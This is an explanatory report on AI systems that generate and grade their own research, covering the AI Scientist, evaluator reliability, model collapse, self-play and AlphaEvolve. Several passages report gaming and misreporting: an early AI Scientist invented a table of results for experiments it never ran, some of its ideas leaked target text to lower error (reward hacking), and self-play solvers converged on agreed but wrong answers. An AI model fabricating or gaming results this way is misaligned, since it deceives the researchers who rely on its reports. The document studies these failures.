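# Limits on AI systems that produce and grade their own research

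## How a self-improving research loop works

A self-improving research loop is an AI system that does research in repeated rounds. It proposes an idea, tests it, grades the result, and uses the grade to choose what to try next or how to change itself. Many current examples run on large language models and study machine learning, because experiments in that field are programs and need no laboratory.

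*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the mid-1960s that machines able to design better machines could bring about an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 expressed the idea mathematically as a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. AI companies now treat self-improvement as a practical prospect. In June 2026 Anthropic said that systems that build, test and improve themselves may arrive sooner than expected, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

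Researchers disagree about whether such a loop can keep going on its own. The answer depends on where its new information comes from, how well it can grade its own work, whether its ideas stay varied, and who picks the questions.

### One round of the AI Scientist

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners released the AI Scientist, a system that handled the whole research cycle from idea to review. Its language models are long out of date, but dozens of later systems follow the same general plan.

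In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) began each run by giving a language model one or two sample ideas and a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The model then proposed a research direction, wrote an experimental plan, and scored its own idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and dropped ideas that were too similar to published work.

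A coding assistant called Aider edited the starting program to carry out the plan. If the program crashed, Aider received the error message and tried again, up to four times. After each experiment it took notes and planned the next, for up to five experiments. It then used the notes and plots to write a conference-style paper, section by section, and looked up references. Finally, another language model, GPT-4o, reviewed the text by filling in a form based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The completed form gave scores, weaknesses and a decision to accept or reject. In one set of runs, 38 of 51 ideas became finished papers, and Lu and colleagues put the overall cost at about $10 to $15 a paper.

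In the design, the finished idea and its review then go into an archive, which the model sees when it proposes its next idea. This step turns the pipeline into a loop, but Lu and colleagues left it out in practice. They generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, so that the work could run in parallel, and saw no drop in the average review score. That suggests the reviews held little that the system could use to find better ideas, although the only measure of "better" was the same automated reviewer. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (March 2026), co-author Jeff Clune still described discoveries that build on the system's own earlier ones as something further research could bring.

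The volume of output has grown faster than the feedback on it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, across all stages of research, AI systems produce plausible work faster than people or machines can show it to be right. It describes FARS, a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours.

### Generators, evaluators and grounding

The generator is the part of a loop that produces candidates, which may be ideas, programs, proofs, papers or training data. An evaluator is anything that gives a candidate a quality score. Several evaluators can assess the same candidate and give it different scores.

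For example, the AI Scientist ran a project on diffusion models, which learn to produce data by removing noise step by step. It proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail. The model that generated the idea scored it 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty, out of ten. The experiments estimated KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of generated points is from the true one, so lower is better. On a dataset shaped like a dinosaur, the estimate fell from 0.989 to 0.862. On another, shaped like two crescents, it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the write-up described as a "3.3% improvement". The automated reviewer gave the paper 5, against about 6 for an average accepted NeurIPS paper, and rejected it.

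Lu and colleagues then read the code and found an error. The detail branch should have worked on an enlarged version of the input, but it used only the first two dimensions, so the enlargement did nothing. They suspected that the paper had explained the gain wrongly, and that it came from the new network's resemblance to a "mixture of experts", a known design in which separate parts specialise. The reviewer had asked for more detail on the enlargement but had not identified the error.

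A verifier is an evaluator that checks a candidate mechanically, such as a proof checker or a test suite. A judge is an evaluator that is a trained or prompted model and can be wrong, as the automated reviewer was here.

Grounding is information that enters the loop from outside the model, such as data, experimental results, proof checks and human verdicts. The KL figures count as grounding because they came from running a program whose results could have been different, but the model's scores for its own idea do not. The reviewer's score is a borderline case. It came from a different model, but that model saw only the text of the paper, which was not always true. An early version of the AI Scientist sometimes invented a whole table of results when its instructions called for experiments it had not run.

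Nearly every score in such a loop is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving what it stands for. For example, a few of the AI Scientist's language-modelling ideas lowered a model's prediction error by leaking to it the text it was supposed to predict.

### Better outputs, better systems, better improvers

People use "self-improvement" for very different kinds of change. ARIS, one of the newer research systems that Kong and colleagues cover, ran more than 20 experiments overnight and raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision. This improved the draft without necessarily making ARIS any better at producing the next paper.

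Ren and colleagues describe an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, as two parts: the model's parameters, and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. The agent improves itself only when a change to its parameters or scaffold lasts beyond the job, so notes and plans that disappear when a job ends don't count. For example, the agent might train on solutions that worked, or edit its own program, as a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

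A further possibility is to improve the procedure that makes the improvements. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round of self-improvement in a form that comes down to

A′ = R(A, F(P(A)))

where A is the current system and A′ the next one. P proposes a changed version of A, F attaches feedback to the proposal, and R decides what to keep. In most systems people write these three procedures and the loop changes only A. That can already compound, because P draws on the current system, and a better A may propose better changes. In a system called Hyperagents the part that proposes changes is itself open to change, so the loop can alter P as well.

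Zhou and colleagues call a system recursively self-improving if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version both for later tasks and for further modifications. An agent that keeps editing its own instructions may qualify under this definition. Forecasters usually use the term for a stronger process, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. There is now plenty of evidence for the weaker kind of self-improvement, but it does not by itself establish the stronger kind.

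The standard for judging improvement can stay fixed or change as the loop runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes this its central division. In bounded self-improvement, the system improves against an evaluator it cannot change. In open-ended self-improvement, the system can also change its tasks, its criteria or its way of improving. A fixed evaluator allows every version of the system to be compared on the same scale. If the criteria change, a higher score may reflect a better system or an easier test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

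The word "open-ended" causes some confusion. Lu and colleagues used it to mean that the AI Scientist ranges widely over possible ideas, which a system can do even if its evaluator never changes.

### How closely people check

Chen and colleagues sort systems by who approves an improvement. In some, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer reads code that an AI system has suggested. In others, an automatic signal picks the changes, and a person audits the outcomes and decides what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, grades and applies its own improvements, and nobody reviews them. Nearly all of the work they surveyed is of the second, bounded kind.

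A-Evolve-Training is an example of a nearly closed loop. For several weeks, it ran the later stages of training for a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds with no person involved, it suggested changes to data and method, launched the runs, read the results and chose which changes to keep. People had set the objective and the range of options it could search beforehand.

People still play a part in these systems. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a later version of the AI Scientist only the theme of a conference workshop. The system wrote its own starting code, and language models chose which experiments to continue. Nobody edited the papers, but the researchers sorted through the output at each stage and picked three papers to submit, checking that the topic fitted the workshop, the code implemented the idea, and the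 format was right. One of the three scored above the acceptance bar at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions.

Lu and colleagues point out that the same papers would have appeared without the human sorting, along with others and at greater total cost. That is true of each individual paper, but it is less reassuring for a loop, because the evaluator's job is to tell good candidates from bad, and people were doing part of that job.

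In 1987, Schmidhuber made a similar objection to Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that rewrote its own rules of thumb. According to Ren and colleagues, the program's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules.

### Ranking the evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank the alternatives to human grading by how far a research loop can rely on them.

Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are the most reliable graders. They accept only what follows from fixed rules, so a loop can run for any number of rounds without keeping a false improvement, but they cannot check whether a statement was worth proving. Execution feedback, which comes from running code, tests or benchmarks, ranks second. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong, and systems eventually learn to game any fixed benchmark. Learned judges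 rank third because they are only as good as the underlying model, and a generator can learn to get high scores from them without doing better work. The model's own signals, such as its confidence or the agreement among its repeated answers, rank last. They take the fewest resources to obtain and are the easiest to game.

More reliable grading methods tend to apply to fewer problems. A proof checker is more reliable than a model's own confidence rating, but it works only on a narrow class of problems, while a model can rate its confidence in any answer.

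Chen and colleagues also argue that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement are those with evaluators near the top. One of their cases is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves programs. They call this link a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law", and their method gives reason for that caution. They gathered 871 papers with searches on seven themes, then added 379 in areas the searches had covered thinly, including evaluators. Most of the first 871 kept the category of the search theme that found them, and keyword rules moved 89 to other categories. The full list is public, but a single annotator made the classifications and corrections, so we don't know how often another reader would have disagreed. About 54 of the added papers were off topic, and the collection includes work inside AI companies only where the companies chose to publish it.

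A more basic difficulty with the pattern is that proofs and code, which have the best evaluators, also allow quick and cheap experiments. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that this draws researchers in. Strong results would therefore cluster near the top of the ranking even if the evaluator mattered less than they think. A fairer test would keep the task the same and change only the evaluator. The ranking is still a sensible first guess about where a loop can run unsupervised.

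### Where the loop might stall

A research loop may take in too little outside information. Models trained repeatedly on model output can get worse and stop reproducing rare cases, which researchers call model collapse. Nobody has yet established how much outside information a loop needs to prevent it.

The evaluator may be too weak to grade the research. Much research has no verifier, and it is unclear whether judges can become good enough to replace one and then stay reliable while a generator optimises against them.

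Ideas may also become less varied even though each one still looks fine, a problem known as diversity collapse. Lu and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the AI Scientist often produced very similar ideas across runs, and even across different language models. Researchers don't yet know whether better search methods can prevent this or only delay it.

A loop may also depend on people to set its direction, which means deciding which questions deserve work and when to abandon one. Chen and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's account of May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code, while choosing problems remained the bottleneck. The dispute is over whether an evaluator could learn to grade that choice too, or whether it has to be settled before there is anything to grade.

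## Whether a loop needs information from outside itself

A loop with no grounding trains on its own output, with nothing from outside to correct it. The effect is easiest to follow if the model is a bell curve instead of a neural network, because the calculation then takes only a few lines.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose a loop starts with real data that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, with variance v₀. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The loop draws n numbers from the data, fits a new Gaussian to them, discards them, draws n fresh numbers from the new curve, and repeats.

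Each refit loses some spread. Say the current curve has mean μ and variance v. The next fit has only the sample to go on, so it measures distances from the sample's own average, x̄, instead of from μ:

v′ = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On the right, the sum averages out at v. The amount subtracted from it is the squared error of a mean of n draws, which averages v/n. The expected new variance is therefore v − v/n, or (1 − 1/n)v, and after t generations it is

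E[vₜ] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ v₀

With n = 100, the variance falls by an average of 1% per generation, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. A few runs that happen to widen pull that average up, and the median run ends with only about 13%.

Now let a tenth of each generation's sample come from the original data. If both sources have the same mean, the pooled variance is 0.1v₀ + 0.9v, and refitting takes off the usual 1%:

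v′ = 0.99 × (0.1v₀ + 0.9v)

The variance stops changing from one generation to the next when v′ equals v, which happens at v = 0.099v₀ / 0.109, or about 91% of v₀. Each refit also shifts the mean slightly, so the means won't stay exactly equal. The gap between them adds to the pooled variance, and including it raises the figure to about 95%.

Rare outcomes disappear first. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of missing from a sample of 100, and if the next model copies that sample exactly, the outcome can never return. For categorical data, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) shows that the chance that two random draws differ shrinks, on average, by the same factor of 1 − 1/n per generation.

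### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They proved that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its variance goes to zero with probability one. This holds even if the fit divides by n − 1 instead of n, a standard correction that keeps the expected variance from shrinking. After many rounds, nearly every run has narrowed, but a very few have widened enough to keep the average over all runs unchanged.

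They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a replacement dataset to train the next model, and this process repeated for nine generations. Training on the real text brought perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, down to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations kept none of the real text, but only slightly when each kept a random 10% of it.

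People running a loop can keep the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. Test error rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

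Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested whether the larger amount of data explained the difference, by giving later models a dataset that was just as large but entirely synthetic. Error still rose, though more slowly than when new data replaced old. Their theory for linear regression predicts this pattern. If new data replace old, error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data are all synthetic but the dataset keeps growing, generation i adds error proportional to 1/i, and the total climbs slowly without limit. If synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data, generation i adds error proportional to 1/i², and the total stays bounded because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65.

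A model whose error stays bounded is not necessarily improving. In models that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories that were treated as real data. The experiment therefore tested whether models can retain what was in their starting dataset, which is a weaker requirement than staying accurate about the world.

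### How small the outside share can get

In an accumulating pool, the original data's share shrinks from a half to a third, then to a quarter, and so on. Zenil argued in an early version of his paper, from January 2026, that degeneration is inevitable if this share shrinks to zero. He replaced that claim with a more careful one in a later version.

Let αₜ be the share of outside data in generation t, with the current model supplying the rest. If each new model learns this mixture perfectly, every round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. The error approaches zero if the sum of the shares over all generations grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition even though they shrink toward zero, and after t rounds the error is 1/(t + 1) of its starting value. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and the error never falls below half its starting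 value.

Real training uses finite samples, for which Zenil also requires the number of outside examples in each generation (the sample size times the outside share) to grow without limit. Under this guarantee, the outside share can vanish only if the amount of outside data keeps rising.

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Jingwei Chen, 2025) describes the protection in terms of entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. Before each refit, a fraction λ of the training target comes from an "entropy reservoir", meaning any source that stays varied. If the reservoir's entropy never falls below s, the model's entropy stays above λs, minus an allowance for imperfect fitting. With no reservoir, entropy falls towards a low level that depends on the sample size. The exact constants may be wrong, because the proof assumes a smoothness that ordinary entropy lacks when probabilities get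 close to zero, as they do in collapse.

A larger difficulty is that uniform random noise qualifies as a reservoir just as real data do. Noise can keep outputs varied, but it can't make them true. In Chen's own test on a small language model, distilgpt2, retraining on randomly sampled output preserved some variety but made the model's predictions of real text much worse. Mixing in 10% real data largely preserved both variety and predictive accuracy.

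Chen also trained an image generator for 60 generations on the images of handwritten digits it produced. Its training losses stayed low while the digits turned into blurs, and only a separate classifier, frozen beforehand, detected the failure. A research loop monitored only through its own scores could get worse in the same way without anyone noticing.

### What computation can add

Model collapse is a problem for loops in which a model learns to imitate its own output. Zenil points out that pure imitation would not improve the model even without collapse, since a perfect copy is the same model. A research loop usually does more than copy, so showing that it needs outside information requires a broader argument.

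That argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D the data a system holds, and Y anything the system computes from D. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about the world but can't add any. A loop that only reprocesses what it has would seem unable to discover anything.

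The theorem is correct, but it does not account for computation. Zenil's example is a list of n positions, one of which contains a 1. The list determines where the 1 is, but a reader with time to check only part of the list may not learn its position. With 1,024 positions, learning the position of the 1 provides 10 bits of information. On average, a reader gains 5.5 bits from checking half the list and the other 4.5 from checking the rest, even though the list never changes.

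Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same objection using AlphaZero, a program that learned board games such as chess and Go by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which can be described briefly. The trained network therefore contains almost no information under classical information theory, although it plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike classical information, epiplexity can grow through computation alone. Proof search is similar, since the axioms already determine which theorems follow and the work is in finding the proofs.

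So the information argument holds for facts that a loop's inputs don't determine, but has little force for conclusions that follow from those inputs. For example, a loop can't work out the boiling point of a new compound if its data and theories don't determine it, but it can, in principle, find a better sorting algorithm without any outside information.

A machine-learning training run on existing data is a computation, so by the inequality its result adds no information beyond what the code and data already determined. It still counts as grounding because, in practice, nobody can know the result without doing the run. A loop that studies machine learning can therefore get a lot of correction without new observations of the world, while one that studies batteries or medicines will eventually need measurements.

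### Sharpening

Language models also contain knowledge that their answers don't reliably reflect. A model may produce a correct answer only some of the time, yet rate it above the alternatives when comparing them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls training that closes this gap "sharpening", because the model learns to reliably produce answers it could already rate as good.

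In Huang and colleagues' simplest method, the model writes N answers to each question, scores them by the probability it assigns to each whole answer, and trains on the highest-scoring ones. The method uses no outside information. The gain comes from computation, because finding a model's most probable complete answer can be extremely hard, while checking how probable a given answer is takes one pass. In tests on seven models and six tasks with N = 50, the selection step alone often beat the usual shortcut of taking the most likely next word at every step. When Huang and colleagues trained some of the models on the selected answers, those models kept much of the advantage.

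The method works only if good answers appear among the model's attempts, a requirement called coverage. If the right answer has a 1% chance on each attempt, 50 attempts include it about 39% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, they include it about 0.5% of the time, and the model mostly learns to prefer the best of its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues prove that a method that deliberately explores unlikely answers can work with less coverage, though it still optimizes for the model's own opinion of what is good.

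*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analysed training methods that reward a model using only its own signals, such as confidence, and found that they all sharpen the distribution the model began with. Training helps where the model's confidence matches correctness and does harm where it doesn't. Once the model gives its preferred answer every time, there is nothing left to sharpen. A loop could therefore make useful progress and then stop, and the stop would be hard to predict from the early progress alone.

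### Schaul's conditions for a closed system

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) makes the most optimistic case for doing without outside information. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a system sealed off from the world can master any capability if it meets three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and match what an outside observer wants, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing power.

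Schaul's example is a sealed system that receives nothing from outside after it starts. It contains a language model, the proof checker Lean, a collection of conjectures and a store of lemmas. The model earns a point for each new proof that passes the checker. It learns to break theorems into parts, adds reusable lemmas to the store, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote.

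By the definition used here, though, this system has plenty of grounding. The proof checker is inside the boundary Schaul draws but outside the model, and the model can't make it accept a bad proof. Much of the disagreement between Schaul and the pessimists is about where to draw that boundary. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

Elsewhere, feedback is the condition that most clearly fails. Schaul considers the ways of training language models and finds that none provides adequate feedback within a closed system. Predicting the next word of human text is grounded, but it matches later uses poorly and gives no guidance beyond the text. Human preferences match what people want, but collecting them brings in information from outside the system. A reward model trained on those preferences can run inside the system, but the system can learn to exploit it.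 Reinforcement learning can correct bad behaviour when the feedback is right, but it cannot correct the feedback itself.

Coverage is also fragile, since a system that chooses its own experience tends to narrow it. Schaul treats capacity as a temporary problem because he assumes that computing power will keep growing. For the other two, he proposes having the system play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score, so that no single score has to capture everything people want. Something still has to decide which games are worth playing. He leaves that to another critic, which must itself stay in line with the observer, so the system needs less outside judgement but still needs some.

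### Self-critique without a check

In the simplest closed loop, a model rereads its answer and tries to improve it. The best-known study of this is by Huang and colleagues (not the Huang cited elsewhere in this report), as described in a survey by Chen and colleagues. It found that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying can make the answers worse. Most newer systems base the critique on something external, such as running code or looking up a source.

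Self-critique has some uses. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology much more than faithfulness to the original. They also report that unaided revision is still somewhat useful when the model is checking explicit constraints. A model can check whether a poem has fourteen lines without outside information, but it may find its own flawed reasoning just as convincing when it rereads it.

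*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) had three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise each of their answers to arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks ten times. The model had only its previous answer to work from in half of the 144 sequences, and got a single outside check at the third round, such as one calculation or one fact, in the other half.

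Without a check, the revisions got smaller over time. DeVilling measured "informational change" by normalised edit distance, roughly the fraction of the text that differs from the previous version. It fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or slipped slightly. In the sequences with a check, change rose by 28%, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after.

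The edit-distance figures are weaker evidence than they look, because edits should also shrink when a model has found the right answer. DeVilling's instructions favoured small edits by telling the models not to add new information except at the check. Any new fact given to a model will change what it writes next, which could explain the rebound, and the paper reports no matching gain in accuracy. The flat accuracy in the unchecked runs is stronger evidence, and it agrees with the earlier work. The models were small ones from 2024, so the rates may not carry over to current ones.

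Outside information isn't always enough either. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, models often fail to correct an error even when shown exactly where it is.

### Self-play with a filter

Self-play gives a sharper test, because the loop trains itself and researchers can remove sources of outside information one at a time. In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), a language model writes all of its own programming problems and then tries to solve them. A program executor supplies the correct answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for both writing and solving problems. R-Zero, also from 2025, has no executor and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

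In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built an Absolute Zero-style loop from a 4-billion-parameter model. A proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and a solver had to predict the output. Grounding could enter at two places. A filter could limit the training pool to problems whose program ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward could depend on the true output, or only on how many of its 16 attempts agreed with each other. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

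They ran the same combinations in a tiny made-up language with 15 operators. Every valid program in it outputs exactly one whole number, and the model has no earlier experience with the language. The table shows the solver's accuracy on test problems.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
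| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the filter on, the Python solver learned almost as well when rewarded for agreement as when rewarded for the true output. Every Python run without the filter collapsed, including those that rewarded the solver for the true output.

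The two kinds of solver failed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts can get full reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. This is easiest on ambiguous problems, so the bad data earned higher rewards than the good. Within about 200 steps, the attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. When the solver was rewarded for the true output instead, the proposer drifted towards programs whose output depended on accidents such as random ordering or the display of decimals, for which a "true" answer meant very little. The tiny language rules out such programs, and solvers rewarded for true outputs remained stable there without a filter.

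Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training pool matters more than how the reward scores it. Their Python results support this well, but only for one small model and one kind of task. In the tiny language, a grounded reward was enough to prevent collapse, which limits the claim. The results also give little evidence about learning, because the test had only 150 problems and a rise from 0.53 to about 0.61 could be chance. A fall to 0.18 is too large to be chance.

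The successful runs with agreement as the reward did use some outside information. The filter ran each program twice in an interpreter to find which questions had stable answers, but it never gave the solver an answer. Sharpening is a likely explanation for the improvement. The answer a model gives most often to a well-posed question tends to be right, so rewarding agreement usually moves the model toward right answers.

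Grounding in only one place could even backfire. With the filter off and the solver rewarded only for agreement, training the proposer on true outputs brought on the Python collapse faster than training it on its own claims. Pu and colleagues think the proposer trained on true outputs wrote cleaner, simpler problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer.

Even the stable loop stopped learning after about 440 steps. It improved quickly for about the first 160, then more slowly by reusing old problems. By the time it stalled, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the pool, because it had nearly stopped producing new ones of useful difficulty. The feedback was still good, but the loop no longer met Schaul's coverage condition. Among other fixes, Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing in problems from outside.

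### How little grounding is enough

Pu and colleagues also weakened the filter in the loop where both roles relied on their own signals, letting it admit a fixed percentage of the problems it should have rejected. At 5%, accuracy on test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several tests still looked normal at 40%, so tracking only that average would have missed the collapse.

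Loosening the filter later was no safer. A loop trained with a strict filter for 150 steps, and then with one that let in 5%, kept pace with the strict version for another 250 steps. By step 450 it had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict version.

These thresholds are much tighter than those for training on a fixed set of tasks. Pu and colleagues cite work by Plesner and colleagues in which a verifier that mislabelled up to 15% of answers still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. They also cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that, on fixed tasks, learning becomes harmful only when a verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The filter at 40% was far from that point, since it admitted every good problem and rejected most of the bad ones. In self-play, however, a bad problem that gets through also changes which problems the proposer writes next, so errors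 lead to more errors.

These studies don't establish a general minimum for outside information, partly because they measure different things. The Gaussian needs a share of real data, the filter needs a low error rate, and a self-critique loop needs a check every so many rounds. There is no agreed way to convert between these measures. Counting outside examples wouldn't solve this, because a single failed experiment might correct much more than a large body of real data. As Zenil notes, such data corrects very little if the model has already learned what it contains.

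It would be useful to know how many experiments or human verdicts a research loop needs for each round of self-generated work, and whether that number rises or falls as the system improves, but nobody has measured this in general. A more capable system might need fewer checks because it makes fewer mistakes, or more because its remaining mistakes are harder to see.

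## Research that proofs, programs and experiments can check

When a program can grade the results, a loop can test every candidate it produces, so the amount of grounding depends mainly on the resources needed to run the test. Early loops of this kind searched for better programs. In 2026 the most striking results came from mathematics.

### Evolving programs against a score

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) had a language model write new versions of one short Python function. A program scored each version, and high-scoring versions went into the prompt for later attempts. FunSearch found new mathematical objects this way, and rules for algorithms that must act before they receive all their input.

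Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines. A person first supplies a working program, which may be crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that turns any version into one or more scores. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
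2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and outputs, and any background the user has given.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent, usually as passages to find and their replacements.
4. The system makes the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its results.

If the system always chose the top scorer as the parent, the search could get stuck on one design. The database therefore draws on two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each of many types and one that lets several populations evolve mostly separately. The evaluator can start with small, easy tests and run the more demanding ones only on programs that do well.

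FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so testing each candidate can take about 100 compute-hours. At those limits, a million FunSearch tests and 3,000 AlphaEvolve tests both take roughly 300,000 hours, though the hardware differs. A better generator can therefore make slower, more realistic checks practical.

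AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. Methods before AlphaEvolve's that needed fewer than 49 either worked only in an arithmetic with two elements or didn't extend to larger matrices by recursion.

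This kind of result is very easy to check. A fixed three-dimensional array T encodes matrix multiplication, and a method with R multiplications is a way of writing T as a sum of R simple terms:

T(a, b, c) = Σᵣ uᵣ(a) vᵣ(b) wᵣ(c), with r running from 1 to R

For 4×4 matrices, each index has 16 possible values, so the check compares 16³ = 4,096 sums with their correct values. Finding the numbers is much harder. AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for them and scored each version by the lowest R it reached and how often it reached it from different random starts. The evaluator rounded the entries to whole or half numbers, so any successful method was exact. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes.

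Novikov and colleagues also chose more than 50 open mathematical problems that ask for the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing of shapes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some gains were tiny. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the systems that run its AI. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in data centres, simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips, and sped up the low-level routines (kernels) that multiply matrices during training. These gains shortened the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve used. FoxxeLabs' *AlphaEvolve's Hidden Year* puts the savings at 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and the speed-up in core kernels at 23%. A full training run speeds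 up by less than 23%, because kernels are only part of it.

AI sped up its own development here, but only in a narrow way. A new kernel has to compute the same result as the old one in less time, and a simplified circuit has to behave exactly like the original. Both are much easier to test than a new idea about how models learn.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Lean, the proof checker in Schaul's example, reads proofs written as code. Anyone relying on its result must check that the code adds no axioms and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which lets a writer skip a step.

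OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. One was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each constraint links two variables and the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that telling the almost solvable puzzles from the almost hopeless ones is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is also NP-hard.

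OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. By November, a talk she gave on it was online (Aaronson, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, 2026).

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe nuclear forces, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page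 written proof.

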